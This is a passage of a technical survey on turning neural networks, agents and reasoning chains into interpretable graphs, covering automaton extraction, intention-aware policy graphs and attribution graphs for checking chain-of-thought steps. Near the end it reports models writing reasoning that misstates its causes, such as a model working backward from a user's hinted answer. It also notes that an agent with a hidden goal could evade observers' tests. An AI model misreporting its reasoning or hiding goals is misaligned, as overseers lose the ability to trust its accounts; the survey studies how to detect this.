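Nobody can check every string, so Weiss and colleagues compare the proposed machine with a second, rougher machine whose states are regions of the hidden-state space. The second machine starts with one region containing all the vectors. The researchers run both machines on the same strings, and when the two conflict, they run the network on those strings to see which machine was wrong. If it was the proposed machine, L\* receives the string as a counterexample. If it was the rougher machine, they split one of its regions, using a small classifier to separate vectors that lead to different results. The process ends when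 the two machines agree or time runs out, but agreement doesn't prove that either machine matches the network.

The method worked well on networks trained to recognise random languages that a 10-state machine can describe. Most of the extracted machines had 10 or 11 states, and they agreed with the networks on more than 99% of strings, even strings of 1,000 symbols. On the same networks, the equal-interval method often produced more than 60,000 states and still hadn't finished after 1,000 seconds.

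Another network had learned to recognise simple email addresses and made no errors on its training and test sets. The extraction quickly revealed that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. But the extraction did not find a small machine that fitted the network. After about three minutes it produced one with 134 states, whose accuracy on the training set was close to chance.

An agent needs a machine that outputs actions. Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extract a Moore machine, in which each state has an action attached to it. They proceed as follows:

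1. They let a trained agent play and record its hidden state at each step, along with the features its network computes from the screen image.
2. They train two autoencoders, one for the hidden states and one for the image features. Each compresses its input into a code made up only of the values −1, 0 and 1, then reconstructs the input from the code.
3. They insert both autoencoders into the network, so that all the information passes through these codes. If the agent then plays worse, they train the modified network to match the original's action probabilities.
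4. They let the modified agent play and list the codes that occur. Each distinct hidden-state code becomes a state, and each observed change of code becomes a transition.
5. They merge states with a standard algorithm that leaves the machine's behaviour unchanged.

A code with 64 positions has $3^{64}$ possible values, but only about 380 occurred in the game Pong, and merging reduced them to three or four. The smallest machine still achieved a perfect score. Its next state depends only on the current image, so Koul and colleagues conclude that the Pong agent doesn't need its memory. Their machine for Bowling instead ignores the image and plays a fixed opening followed by a repeating loop.

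The results were worse on Breakout, where the original network scored 773 and the modified versions scored 423 at most. After clearing the first board, the agent has to press the fire button to continue, but the modified network never did because its codes hadn't captured this rare situation. *Verifiable RNN-Based Policies for POMDPs Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2020) uses a similar method to extract a machine so that a program can check it against a formal specification.

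Koul and Fern later helped write *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (Danesh et al., 2020), which warns against relying on the smallest machines. The merging step ignores meaning, so a single state may cover images that a person would consider quite different. The team kept the full machines and shortened only the stretches that contain no decisions. They then deleted all but one branch wherever the image affected what happened next. In all seven Atari games they studied, the agent scored just as well by following a fixed list of moves without looking at the screen.

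There are two opposite accounts of how a network plays Pong: the agent either reacts to the image without using memory, or plays from memory without using the image. Both produce a perfect game because the versions of Pong used are deterministic. The same moves always lead to the same images, so either the image or the time step is enough to determine the next move. In Lunar Lander, a less predictable task, 184 of the machine's 195 decision points remained after the same pruning. A machine can therefore match an agent's behaviour exactly without showing what information the agent relies on.

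A transformer is harder to convert because it carries no single hidden state from one step to the next. Dedieu and colleagues avoided this problem by making their transformer choose from 1,000 stored vectors, which then served as the nodes of a graph.

### Graphs from records of behaviour

The second route leads to a policy graph. An observer defines its states by predicates, which are statements that are either true or false, such as "the robot holds the key", and estimates two things for each state $s$ from many runs: how often the agent is in it, $P(s)$, and what happens next,

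$$P(s', a \mid s) = P(a \mid s)\, P(s' \mid s, a)$$

The first factor is the agent's choice of action $a$, and the second is the world's response. In 2017, Hayes and Shah used policy graphs to explain in plain language when a robot performs an action. For example, a robot might move north when it is carrying a part and is south of the delivery area.

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, group states automatically, using observed transitions and a value function, which estimates future reward. According to *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2020), they group states by measuring how important each feature of a state is, and the size of the explanations grew only linearly while the number of possible states grew exponentially.

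Language-model agents leave long written records of their actions. In *Automata from Agent Traces*, Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) reduce each message in a record to an activity, such as the name of the tool the agent called. They arrange the activity sequences in a tree, merge all points that follow the same activity, and drop most transitions that occur only once. Each state in the resulting graph represents the agent's most recent activity. If a coding agent searches, edits and searches again, the graph contains a loop between "search" and "edit". Across 12 datasets, the graphs had 7 to 43 states, and each took less than a second to build.

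These graphs have almost no memory of earlier steps. Cho and colleagues report that the graphs' basic predictions of the next step are practically the same as those from a table of which activity follows which. Even so, a run's path through the graph helps predict whether it will fail. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, predictions for a coding agent scored 0.80, compared with 0.72 for simpler statistics such as the length of the run. The best score, 0.94, was for customer service in telecoms. An early-warning monitor had an F1 score of 0.904, slightly below the 0.914 that labelling every run a failure would have scored, because 84% of the runs failed.

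For one set of customer-service tasks, Cho and colleagues built a single graph from the runs of four language models that could fully replay each model's runs. They take this as evidence that the tools, tasks and prompts shape the graph more than the model does. Perfect replay is weak support for this, since the graph already contains the transitions of all four models. Graphs built separately for each model are more informative, because they share a core of 80–92% of their transitions. If Cho and colleagues are right, such a graph mainly describes the job the agent was given, and it could be hard to find differences between the models' goals in it.

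### How does a policy graph measure intention?

*Intention-aware policy graphs* (Gimenez-Abalos, Alvarez-Napagao and colleagues, 2024) adds goals to the graph as hypotheses that an observer can test. It defines a desire $d$ as a pair $\langle S_d, a_d \rangle$, where $S_d$ is the set of states in which the agent could fulfil the desire immediately and $a_d$ is the action that would fulfil it. In the video game Overcooked, two agents make and deliver onion soup. The desire to deliver soup covers the states in which the agent holds soup and faces the service counter, and its action is "interact". *Explaining Autonomous Vehicles with Intention-aware Policy Graphs* (2025) allows several actions per desire. For example, a car can let a pedestrian cross by braking or stopping.

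The first test of a desire is how often the agent takes the action when it has the opportunity. If it never does, the observer can reject the hypothesis. But such opportunities are rare, so this test leaves most of the agent's behaviour unexplained. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues therefore define the intention $I_d(s)$ as the probability that an agent in state $s$ will go on to fulfil the desire:

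$$I_d(s) = \sum_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,d)} P(p)\, P(a_d \mid \mathrm{last}(p))$$

The sum runs over all paths $p$ from $s$ to a state in $S_d$ that don't fulfil the desire along the way. $P(p)$ is the probability of the path, and $\mathrm{last}(p)$ is the state where it ends. For a state outside $S_d$, the intention is simply the average of the intentions in the states that may come next, weighted by their probabilities:

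$$I_d(s) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, I_d(s')$$

For a state inside $S_d$, the probability of fulfilling the desire is the probability of taking $a_d$ immediately plus the probability of doing something else first and fulfilling the desire later. The algorithm starts from the states in $S_d$ and works backwards, ignoring contributions below a cutoff, usually 0.0001.

This cutoff matters because the formula has no time limit. Suppose an agent moves at random but keeps returning to every state, and sometimes takes the desired action when it can. It will eventually fulfil the desire, so the exact intention is 1 in every state, and only the cutoff keeps the computed values below 1. If the runs have a real end, the graph needs states that represent that end.

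### Four states, worked by hand

The following numbers are invented. The robot from the beginning of the report may want to open the locked door. It can be in four states, and each action always has the same result. The run ends when the robot parks or turns the key, which opens the door.

| State | What the robot does | Intention to open the door |
|---|---|---|
| In the hall, no key | Walks to the table (0.5), rattles the handle (0.25), parks (0.25) | 0.48 |
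| At the table, no key | Takes the key to the door (0.8), parks (0.2) | 0.72 |
| At the door with the key | Turns the key (0.9), parks (0.1) | 0.90 |
| Parked | Stays parked (1.0) | 0 |

At the door with the key, the intention is the probability of turning the key, 0.9. At the table it is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. Rattling the handle leaves the robot in the hall, so the value there appears on both sides of the equation:

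$$I = 0.5 \times 0.72 + 0.25\, I, \qquad \text{so} \qquad I = \frac{0.36}{0.75} = 0.48$$

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues use these values to answer three kinds of question:

- What does the agent intend to do? The answer lists every desire whose intention is at least as high as a commitment threshold $C$, which the user chooses. With $C = 0.4$, the robot in the hall intends to open the door. With $C = 0.5$, it doesn't.
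- How will it do this? The answer follows the next state with the highest intention until the agent can fulfil the desire. For the robot, this means walking to the table, taking the key to the door and turning it. Another version samples many possible futures and also shows the ones that fail.
- Why did it take this action? The answer is the expected change in intention. Walking to the table raises the robot's intention from 0.48 to 0.72. Rattling the handle leaves it unchanged and parking reduces it to 0. If an action doesn't raise the intention on average but sometimes does, the answer presents it as a gamble. Buying a lottery ticket is such an action.

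The threshold also determines two scores for the graph as a whole. Interpretability is the share of time the agent spends in states with at least one intention above the threshold. Reliability is the average intention in those states, which is how often the agent should go on to fulfil the intentions attributed to it. If every run starts in the hall, the robot takes 20 of every 38 steps before a run ends in the hall, 10 at the table and 8 at the door with the key. With $C = 0.5$, only the last two states count, so interpretability is 18/38, or 47%, and reliability is (10 × 0.72 + 8 × 0.9)/18 = 0.8.

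Suppose the observer records only whether the robot has the key, not where it is. The hall and the table merge into a single state, "no key", which accounts for 30 of the 38 steps. From there, the robot stays in the same state with probability 0.5, reaches the door with the key with probability 0.27, and parks with probability 0.23. The intention in the merged state is 0.27 × 0.9/0.5 = 0.48 (using unrounded values).

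| Threshold | Interpretability, hall and table separate | Reliability, hall and table separate | Interpretability, merged | Reliability, merged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 100% | 0.63 | 100% | 0.57 |
| 0.5 | 47% | 0.80 | 21% | 0.90 |
| 0.8 | 21% | 0.90 | 21% | 0.90 |

The merged graph still gives the right overall success rate, with 48% of runs ending with an open door. But it no longer shows that the robot's chance of opening the door rises when it reaches the table, and it can't be used to explain why the robot walks there. At a threshold of 0.5, reliability rises after the merger, because the only state left above the threshold is the easiest one to explain.

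### What did the method find in Overcooked?

Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues trained agents in five kitchens and built each graph from 1,500 episodes of up to 400 steps. They tested the desires to deliver soup, to start cooking in an empty pot and to add onions to a pot already in use. In a kitchen that separates the two agents, one agent had an attributed intention 77% of the time at a threshold of 0.5, and was expected to fulfil it in 91% of cases. Its partner couldn't reach the pots or the service counter, so these desires explained none of its behaviour. The researchers suggest adding other desires, such as putting an onion on the counter between the two agents.

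In another kitchen, an agent trained to work with an imitation of a human player seemed to do well, but its partner had done all the work. The agent's graph revealed this because it contained no state in which the agent could have fulfilled any of the three desires.

The method can also help find stretches of a run that need a closer look. In one run, an agent had no clear intention between steps 200 and 280. Both pots contained finished soup, and the agent was waiting for a plate that its partner didn't pass. From about step 300, the same agent stood by the service counter with soup in its hands and kept trying to interact with an onion on another counter. The researchers suspect that it had learned to keep that counter clear and had never encountered an onion there while holding soup. They couldn't confirm this from the graph, because the situation had not come up in the runs used to build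 it.

### Do the predicates capture what matters to the agent?

A graph may look fine even when the observer has omitted an important predicate. One way to check is to play the game from the graph, choosing each action according to the probabilities in the current state. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues did this for the agent that had waited for the plate. The original pair scored about 108 points. The score fell to zero when the graph left out the partner's position, but did not fall when the graph included it. The interpretability and reliability scores hardly differed between these graphs. Both are calculated from the graph's own probabilities, so they can't be used to detect that something the agent depends on is missing.

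Measures of randomness can mislead too. Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues describe an agent that is rewarded for going up at a green light and penalised for going up at a red one. It goes up at green, left at yellow, and in any direction but up at red. Green lights are rare. A graph that merges green with yellow makes the agent's actions look more predictable on average than one that merges red with yellow, but it hides the only light at which the agent goes up. Stating the desires in advance helps because the observer can then see that the first graph has no separate state for "the light is green".

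The researchers don't claim a general method for finding good predicates. They recommend starting with a guess and revising it wherever the agent's behaviour remains unexplained. Decision trees can choose predicates automatically, but people may not understand the result. In complex environments such as chess, which the researchers leave to future work, even the best automatic grouping would lose information that the explanations need.

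### Can several goals fit the same graph?

The intention measure gives the probability that something will happen, whether or not the agent is aiming for it. Suppose we test a second desire for the robot, to take the key from the table. In the hall, the intention for this desire is 0.5 × 0.8/0.75 = 0.53, higher than the 0.48 for opening the door. At a threshold of 0.5, we would conclude that the robot in the hall intends to take the key but not to open the door. A step on the way to a goal is always at least as likely as the goal, and so is any unavoidable side effect. We therefore can't tell from the numbers whether the robot wants the door open or collects keys and then tries them out.

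To tell these goals apart, we would have to change the agent's environment, for example by removing the door, as Arghal and colleagues did with GPT-OSS-20B. A policy graph built from runs with a locked door would contain no data on what the agent does when there is no door. Similarly, a self-driving car that brakes only for pedestrians and one that brakes for any obstacle produce the same graph if every obstacle in the records is a pedestrian.

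Gimenez-Abalos and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They concede that attributing an intention to an opaque agent may not be strictly correct, but argue that people do it constantly and that it is useful in practice. They want a person to propose the desires, because a program that searched the statistics for them might pick up chance correlations. This protects against some false goals, but a person can only test the goals they think of. An agent with a hidden goal could score well on every desire the observer proposes.

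They also acknowledge that a policy graph can't properly explain why an agent didn't take some other action, since that would require a causal model and not only statistics. If the agent has rarely taken the other action, they suggest having it try that action more often and updating the graph. This is more feasible for an agent in a video game than for one already deployed in a hospital or on a road. The states that most need an explanation are often the rarest, so the graph has the least data about them.

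Cho and colleagues face a similar limit with their records of language-model agents. They cite a 1967 theorem by E. Mark Gold, which implies that examples of what a process does aren't enough in general to identify it without examples of what it can't do. They therefore claim to recover only the transitions they observed, not the mechanism that produced them.

A low intention is also ambiguous, because the robot may have no interest in the door or may be looking for the key in the wrong room. Decoding the robot's beliefs from its activations could help tell these two cases apart.

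## How is a long chain of reasoning turned into a graph, and can the graph reveal mistakes?

An attribution graph explains one output token, but a reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning before answering, may produce thousands of tokens per problem. The 20 solutions to maths problems studied in *Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar et al., 2025) averaged 4,208 tokens and 144 sentences. One attribution graph per token would mean over 4,000 graphs for an average solution, far too many to label by hand. For long chains, researchers therefore use larger nodes, such as sentences, groups of similar steps or whole subtasks.

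### Sentences as nodes

Bogdan and colleagues used a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They chose ten problems that it solves between 25% and 75% of the time and took one correct and one incorrect solution for each. Each sentence in a solution became a node in the graph.

To measure how much a sentence matters, they resample the solution. They let the model finish it 100 times from just after the sentence, and 100 times from just before it, so that the model can write something else. They then discard the cases in which the replacement means nearly the same as the original. The importance of sentence $S_i$ is

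$$\mathrm{importance}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left[\,p(A' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)\;\|\;p(A)\,\right]$$

Here $p(A)$ is the distribution of final answers when the model continues from $S_i$, and $p(A')$ is the distribution when it writes a different sentence $T_i$ instead. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}[p \| q]$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, $\sum p \ln(p/q)$, which is zero if the two distributions are identical. Suppose 80% of completions give the answer 19 and 20% give 20 with $S_i$, but 30% give 19 and 70% give 20 with $T_i$. The importance is then 0.3 ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 ln(0.7/0.2), or about 0.58.

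Sentences that state a plan or express doubt, such as "Wait, I made a mistake", had more influence on the answer than sentences that calculate or recall facts. Calculations matter most under an older method, which interrupts the model after each sentence and forces it to answer immediately. Bogdan and colleagues think earlier sentences may already have determined the calculation. Once the model has decided to convert a number to decimal, it will do the conversion in almost every completion, so the decision changes the answer more than the arithmetic does.

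The same completions provide the edges. For a later sentence $S'$,

$$\mathrm{importance}(S_i \to S') = P(S' \mid S_i) - P(S' \mid T_i \not\approx S_i)$$

where each probability is the share of completions that contain a sentence close in meaning to $S'$. An edge of 0.5 means that the later sentence turns up 50 percentage points more often if the model has written the earlier one. A negative edge means that the earlier sentence makes the later one less likely. These edges are causal, but they measure total effects, so a strong edge from sentence 13 to sentence 34 may run entirely through the sentences in between. The method is also expensive. With 100 completions per sentence, a typical solution needs about 14,400.

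### Blocking attention to a sentence

To isolate direct effects, Bogdan and colleagues kept the text of the solution fixed and stopped all later tokens from attending to one sentence, in every layer and head. They measured how much the model's predictions changed for the tokens of each later sentence. Suppose sentence 13 begins a conversion and sentence 32 states the result. When sentence 13 is blocked, the model can still use the result in sentence 32 to predict sentence 34, so the edge from 13 to 34 may be weak even if resampling makes it strong.

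The two sets of edges agree only loosely. Their rank correlation was positive in 19 of the 20 solutions but averaged 0.20, or 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart. Bogdan and colleagues consider this substantial, because the methods measure partly different effects and resampling is noisy. But with a correlation of 0.20, two graphs of the same solution could differ in most of their strongest edges. The attention method also leaves a gap in the middle of the model's own text, which never happens in training, so some of the measured change may be a reaction to the gap.

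A third measure uses attention without intervening on it. Some attention heads, mostly in later layers, concentrate on a few earlier sentences, and Bogdan and colleagues call them receiver heads. These heads tend to focus on the same sentences, and the ones that receive the most attention are again plans, doubts and checks. Switching off receiver heads lowered accuracy more than switching off random heads. But the attention a sentence received from these heads had a correlation of only 0.22 with its effect on later sentences under resampling, and the attention scores also depend on the sentence's position in the solution.

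In one example, a model is asked how many bits the base-16 number 66666 has in base 2. It first reasons that five digits at four bits each make 20 bits, which is wrong because the leading 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three. The share of completions that reach the correct answer, 19, falls steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rises sharply at sentence 13, where the model starts converting the number to decimal. Forcing an immediate answer doesn't reveal this turning point, because the model hasn't yet worked anything out.

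The attention edges connect distant parts of the same solution. Sentence 12, where the model decides to recheck the 20 bits, has an edge to sentence 43, where it notes that its two results conflict. Both sentences lead to the explanation of the conflict at the end of the solution (sentences 65 and 66). Another pair of edges runs from the decimal value in sentence 32 to the decision to verify it in sentence 46 and its confirmation in sentence 59.

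The falling share of correct completions also shows quite precisely where the mistake occurs, but only to someone who already knows the correct answer. Without that answer, a researcher can see that sentence 13 changed the model's answer but cannot tell whether the change was an improvement.

### Clusters of hidden states as nodes

In *Topology of Reasoning*, Minegishi, Furuta and colleagues (2025) build their nodes from activations. They treat each line of the written reasoning as a step and average the model's residual stream over that step's tokens, usually at a layer 90% of the way through the model. K-means clustering then sorts the averages from all the problems in a dataset into 200 groups. Each group is a node, and an edge runs from each step's group to the next step's group. Some groups have an obvious theme, such as multiplication, addition or lines that begin with "Wait".

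An edge in this graph means only that one kind of step followed another. It is not evidence that the earlier step caused the later one, because no one intervened on the steps. The method resembles extracting automata from recurrent networks, with a new graph for each problem.

Minegishi and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, a reasoning model, with Qwen2.5-32B, the ordinary model it was made from. They used three measures:

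- A cycle occurs when the model leaves a node and later returns to it. The reasoning model had about five returns per problem on average, while the ordinary model's graphs mostly had no cycles.
- The diameter is the longest of all the shortest paths between two connected nodes, with each edge as long as the distance between its two cluster centres. It was larger for the reasoning model at every layer they examined.
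- The small-world index compares how tightly neighbouring nodes are connected, and how long the paths are, with what one would expect in a random graph. It was about six times higher for the reasoning model.

Cycles were also more common on harder problems. Minegishi and colleagues link them to moments when a model reconsiders an earlier result. They suggest that returning to earlier states and exploring widely help explain why reasoning models do better.

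A simpler explanation is that reasoning models write longer solutions, and the comparison doesn't adjust for length. A chain of 10 steps that jumped between 200 groups at random would return to a group it had already visited about 17% of the time, and a chain of 50 steps would almost always do so. A longer chain is also more likely to contain a long path. The small-world index isn't independent evidence, because a model that returns to nodes more often will tend to have a higher index. A chain that never returns to a node can't contain three nodes that are all connected to one another, so it scores zero for how tightly neighbours are connected.

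Cycles are not always a good sign, even on Minegishi and colleagues' account. Their 14-billion-parameter model had a cycle in every graph on AIME 2024, a set of competition problems, but was less accurate than the 32-billion-parameter one. It kept switching between languages, and they suspect that this caused some of its cycles. In another experiment, they trained a model on each of two versions of a small set of worked solutions. The newer version led to graphs with larger diameters and higher accuracy on AIME 2024 (56.7% instead of 50.0%, a difference of two problems out of 30).

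### Tracing the answer back to the prompt

To find which parts of a prompt an answer depends on, standard attribution methods score all earlier tokens by their influence on one output token. These methods work poorly when a long chain of reasoning separates the prompt from the answer. In *Towards Long-Horizon Interpretability*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen-3 8B a task that required finding several facts scattered through a long text. The 10% of input tokens with the highest scores included 26% of the tokens that held the relevant facts when the model answered directly, but only 9% when it reasoned first, although it answered correctly both times. The reasoning tokens just before the answer received most of the attribution.

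Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, solve this by including influence that passes through earlier sentences. They also call the graph their method, CAGE, produces an attribution graph, but its nodes are pieces of text (tokens in the definition, sentences in practice) rather than features inside the model. For each sentence the model writes, an existing attribution method scores the influence of the prompt and of all earlier sentences. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and divides the rest by their total, so that the edge weights into each generated sentence add up to 1. It then adds up the influence over paths of every length, using the same matrix sum that researchers use to rank nodes when they prune an attribution graph of features.

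In an invented example, the prompt has two sentences, P and Q. The model writes one sentence of reasoning, R, and then the answer. R gets 0.75 of its influence from P and 0.25 from Q. The answer gets 0.8 from R and 0.1 from each of P and Q. P and Q look equally important if we count only direct edges, but including the paths through R gives P a total influence on the answer of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.7 and Q a total of 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.3.

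Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. It improved attribution quality by up to 40% on average, and the largest single gain was 134%. Each edge in a CAGE graph represents a share of credit, so it can only be as good as the attribution method that supplied the scores. The graph also cannot represent a sentence that made the answer less likely, because, according to Walker and Ewetz, negative values would cancel out or grow out of control along the paths. They describe CAGE as an abstraction for tracing influence through the text, not as a direct interpretation of the model's internal computation.

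Pan and colleagues object that CAGE is slow and too coarse because it works with whole sentences. Their own method, FlashTrace, scores influence on a whole stretch of tokens at once. It then repeats the calculation with the reasoning tokens that received credit as the target, weighted by how much they received. They report that it runs more than 130 times faster than existing methods.

### Graphs of an agent's work

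When an agent carries out a research project by writing code, running it and reading the results, its record can be too long to graph sentence by sentence. *Graph of Trace* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead makes each completed subtask a node, such as "preprocess the data" or "train a classifier". The agent reports each subtask to a second language model, the monitor, which adds it as a node and decides which earlier subtasks, its parents, it depends on. A program rejects any node that would create a loop or refer to a parent that doesn't exist.

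Five experts in AI, neuroscience and biology used the system in seven case studies, most of which reproduced or analysed published research. They judged 101 of 103 nodes and 120 of 125 edges to be correct. The wrong edges tended to occur when the monitor failed to connect a final report to all the experiments it summarised, or when it attached a new branch to the end of the previous one after a long run, which made independent work look sequential.

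The edges show dependencies that the monitor inferred. Nobody removed a subtask to see whether the later ones changed, so the graph could include a data-cleaning step that had no effect on the result. The experts rated the graph 4.29 out of 5 for usability, compared with 2.51 for raw logs and code. The size of that gap is doubtful because one of the ratings behind the lower figure is 0.8, on a scale that is supposed to start at 1. The study didn't test whether people find more of an agent's mistakes with the graph than without it.

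Cho and colleagues' simpler graphs of tool calls helped predict whether a run would fail, but such a prediction doesn't show which step was wrong.

### Checking each step by its computation

In *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* (2026), Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues at Meta built an attribution graph of features for each step of a solution to see whether the graph's statistics differ between correct and incorrect steps. They used Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an ordinary chat model, because the searching and backtracking in reasoning models would make single steps harder to isolate.

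The method has four stages:

1. They train a transcoder for each MLP layer and put the transcoders in place of the layers.
2. For each step of the model's solution, they compute an attribution graph at the step's last token.
3. They prune the graph and reduce it to a fixed list of numbers.
4. A classifier, trained on steps with known labels, predicts from these numbers whether the step is correct. They used gradient boosting, which combines many small decision trees.

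The numbers fall into three groups, none of which depends on what the features mean. Global statistics include the number of nodes left after pruning, the probability of the top output token and the model's uncertainty between tokens. Node statistics describe how active and influential the features are and how they are spread across the layers. Topological statistics describe the shape of the graph, including its density, its most central nodes and the shortest path from an input token to the output.

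Zhao and colleagues used three datasets: logical expressions made of "true" and "false", arithmetic expressions with single-digit numbers, and GSM8K, a set of school maths word problems. Llama 3.3 70B, a larger model, judged whether each step was correct. For the logical and arithmetic expressions, a program also checked the steps, and the team kept only the steps on which the program and Llama agreed. They also discarded everything after the first mistake in a solution, because it's unclear whether a valid calculation with a wrong number should count as correct. When people checked about 700 of the logical and arithmetic steps, they agreed with Llama on 84.1% and with each other on 87.3%. Most of the disagreements were about steps that followed an earlier mistake.

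### What do the scores mean when mistakes are rare?

The main metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability, as a percentage, that a randomly chosen incorrect step gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 50, and a perfect classifier gives 100. Suppose two incorrect steps get error scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones get 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The incorrect step has the higher score in five of the six possible pairs, so AUROC is 83.

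The baselines include measures of the model's uncertainty, measures of how its activations change from layer to layer, and probes trained on each step's average activations.

| Dataset | Incorrect steps | AUROC, graph | AUROC, best baseline | Average precision, graph | Average precision, best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 0.2% | 75.9 | 58.8 | 1.0% | 0.4% |
| Arithmetic | 1.2% | 92.5 | 76.5 | 28.9% | 5.6% |
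| GSM8K | 6.6% | 70.2 | 62.6 | 14.3% | 10.8% |

The graphs beat every baseline on all three datasets. But AUROC doesn't depend on how common mistakes are, while a person using the classifier mainly wants to know its precision, the share of flagged steps that are incorrect. The last two columns show precision averaged over all possible thresholds.

Out of 10,000 arithmetic steps, about 120 are incorrect. To catch 95% of them, or 114, the classifier must also flag 37.1% of the 9,880 correct steps, which is about 3,660 false alarms. About 3% of its warnings would be right. If half of all steps were incorrect, 72% of its warnings would be right at the same threshold. On GSM8K, catching 95% of the mistakes means flagging about four out of five correct steps.

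When Zhao and colleagues plotted the statistics in two dimensions, the incorrect steps formed a dense group inside the much wider spread of correct ones. Some regions contained only correct steps, so a classifier based on these statistics can confidently identify some steps as correct. But it can't distinguish most mistakes from the correct steps that resemble them.

The comparison also favours the graphs somewhat. The baseline with the highest AUROC on each dataset is a simple uncertainty score that needs no training, whereas the graph classifier learned from thousands of labelled steps and had two uncertainty measures among its inputs. The probes were trained in a similar way but scored only 53 to 56. A classifier trained on all the uncertainty scores together would have been a stronger baseline.

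### How much does the shape of the graph matter?

Zhao and colleagues describe their results as evidence that mistakes leave "structural fingerprints" in the graph. When they removed one family of statistics at a time on the arithmetic dataset, AUROC fell from 92.5 to 88.3 without the node statistics, to 89.6 without the global ones and to 90.9 without the topological ones. The classifier thus relied less on the graph's shape than on how active and influential the features are, which can be measured without considering shape. The families overlap, so removing one may understate its value, but the result gives little reason to believe that a mistake has a recognisable shape.

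Transfer between tasks was also weak. The table gives AUROC for each combination of training and test data.

| Trained on | Tested on logic | Tested on arithmetic | Tested on GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | 75.9 | 69.6 | 44.4 |
| Arithmetic | 61.6 | 92.5 | 57.0 |
| GSM8K | 45.8 | 55.1 | 70.2 |
| All three | 65.2 | 90.5 | 70.6 |
| Best baseline | 58.8 | 76.5 | 62.6 |

Two of the combinations are worse than guessing. Zhao and colleagues conclude that different kinds of reasoning fail in different ways. Difficult steps are more likely to be incorrect, so the classifier might also have learned what difficult steps look like in each format. The researchers compared the methods separately on expressions with 5, 7 and 10 operators, and the graphs still outperformed the other methods, which makes this less of a concern.

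In another experiment, they moved the graph to the last token before the step, when the model had not yet written any of it. AUROC was still 86.0 on arithmetic, well above the best baseline, and 70.3 on GSM8K, practically unchanged. A classifier that does this well in advance may be detecting a faulty plan, or it may be detecting that a hard step is coming. Placing the graph at the usual position, the last token of the step, has a different problem. At the end of "7 * 14 = 98", the graph strictly explains the token that comes after 98, not why the model chose to multiply.

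### Two repaired calculations

Zhao and colleagues also tried to correct mistakes by intervening in the model's computation. The model had to evaluate (7 * ((5 + 9) + 7)). It correctly computed 5 + 9 = 14 but then wrote 7 * 14 = 98, multiplying before it had added the last 7. The classifier flagged this step, and an unusually high activation late in the network contributed most to the flag. The team traced this activation to a feature in the last layer associated with multiplication. When they set the feature to zero and let the model write the step again, it wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and then 7 * 21 = 147, which is correct.

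In the other case, the model had to evaluate (−(5 + (4 * 9))). It reached 41 but then subtracted it from −1 and got −42. Strengthening a multiplication feature made the model multiply 41 by −1 instead.

These repairs show that features in the graph can control which operation the model writes next. They are weaker evidence that the statistics identify the cause of a mistake, because suppressing a multiplication feature would probably discourage multiplication in a correct step too, and in both cases the researchers already knew which operation was needed. The researchers present the repairs as a proof of concept and don't report how often the procedure works. They regard the method as a scientific instrument rather than a practical checker, since it needs trained transcoders and a separate graph for every step.

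### When the written reasoning misreports its causes

A chain of reasoning can be free of mistakes and still misrepresent how the model reached its answer. Zhao and colleagues cite substantial evidence that written reasoning is unreliable in this way. Turpin and colleagues reported in 2023 that models asked to explain their reasoning step by step can give unfaithful explanations. In 2025, Arcuschin and colleagues found the same in ordinary use, and Chen and colleagues found it in reasoning models. Bogdan and colleagues cite other studies in which many sentences in a chain could be deleted or rewritten with little effect on accuracy.

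In the hinted cosine problem, Claude 3.5 Haiku got its value for the cosine by working backward from the answer the user suggested. A graph drawn from the meaning of its sentences would instead have an edge from the cosine to the final answer, and would look like an honest calculation.

Resampling measures how each sentence affects the rest of the solution, so it doesn't assume that the text describes the model's reasoning accurately. But the graph has no node for a cause that the model never writes down. If a hint in the prompt determines the answer, the model will reach that answer whichever sentences it writes, and every sentence will have an importance close to zero. The same thing happens if the model can answer without written reasoning or reliably corrects its own mistakes. Bogdan and colleagues chose problems that the model solves only some of the time, which makes such cases less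 likely in their data, so their results may exaggerate how much sentences matter on easier questions.

A CAGE graph includes the prompt, so it could in principle show an edge from the user's hint to the value of the cosine. It couldn't show how the model computed that value; a researcher needs a graph of the computation for that. But a computation graph covers only a single token, so it wouldn't show that a decision in sentence 13 changed the answer fifty sentences later.

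Zhao and colleagues' classifier uses graphs of the computation, but its labels mark only whether the text is correct. If a model copied an answer from a hint and then wrote a valid derivation, every step would be labeled correct. To detect this kind of misreporting, the classifier would need examples of steps whose real causes researchers have established another way, such as by changing the hint and checking whether the supposed calculation changes too.

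## How do we know that a graph matches what the model computes?

An attribution graph describes the local replacement model, but readers usually want to know about the original model. How well the graph describes the original depends on how similarly the two models work, and they can differ in several ways. Even if they worked identically, several incompatible graphs could pass the same tests, a problem that affects all circuit research.

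### Agreement on half of the tokens

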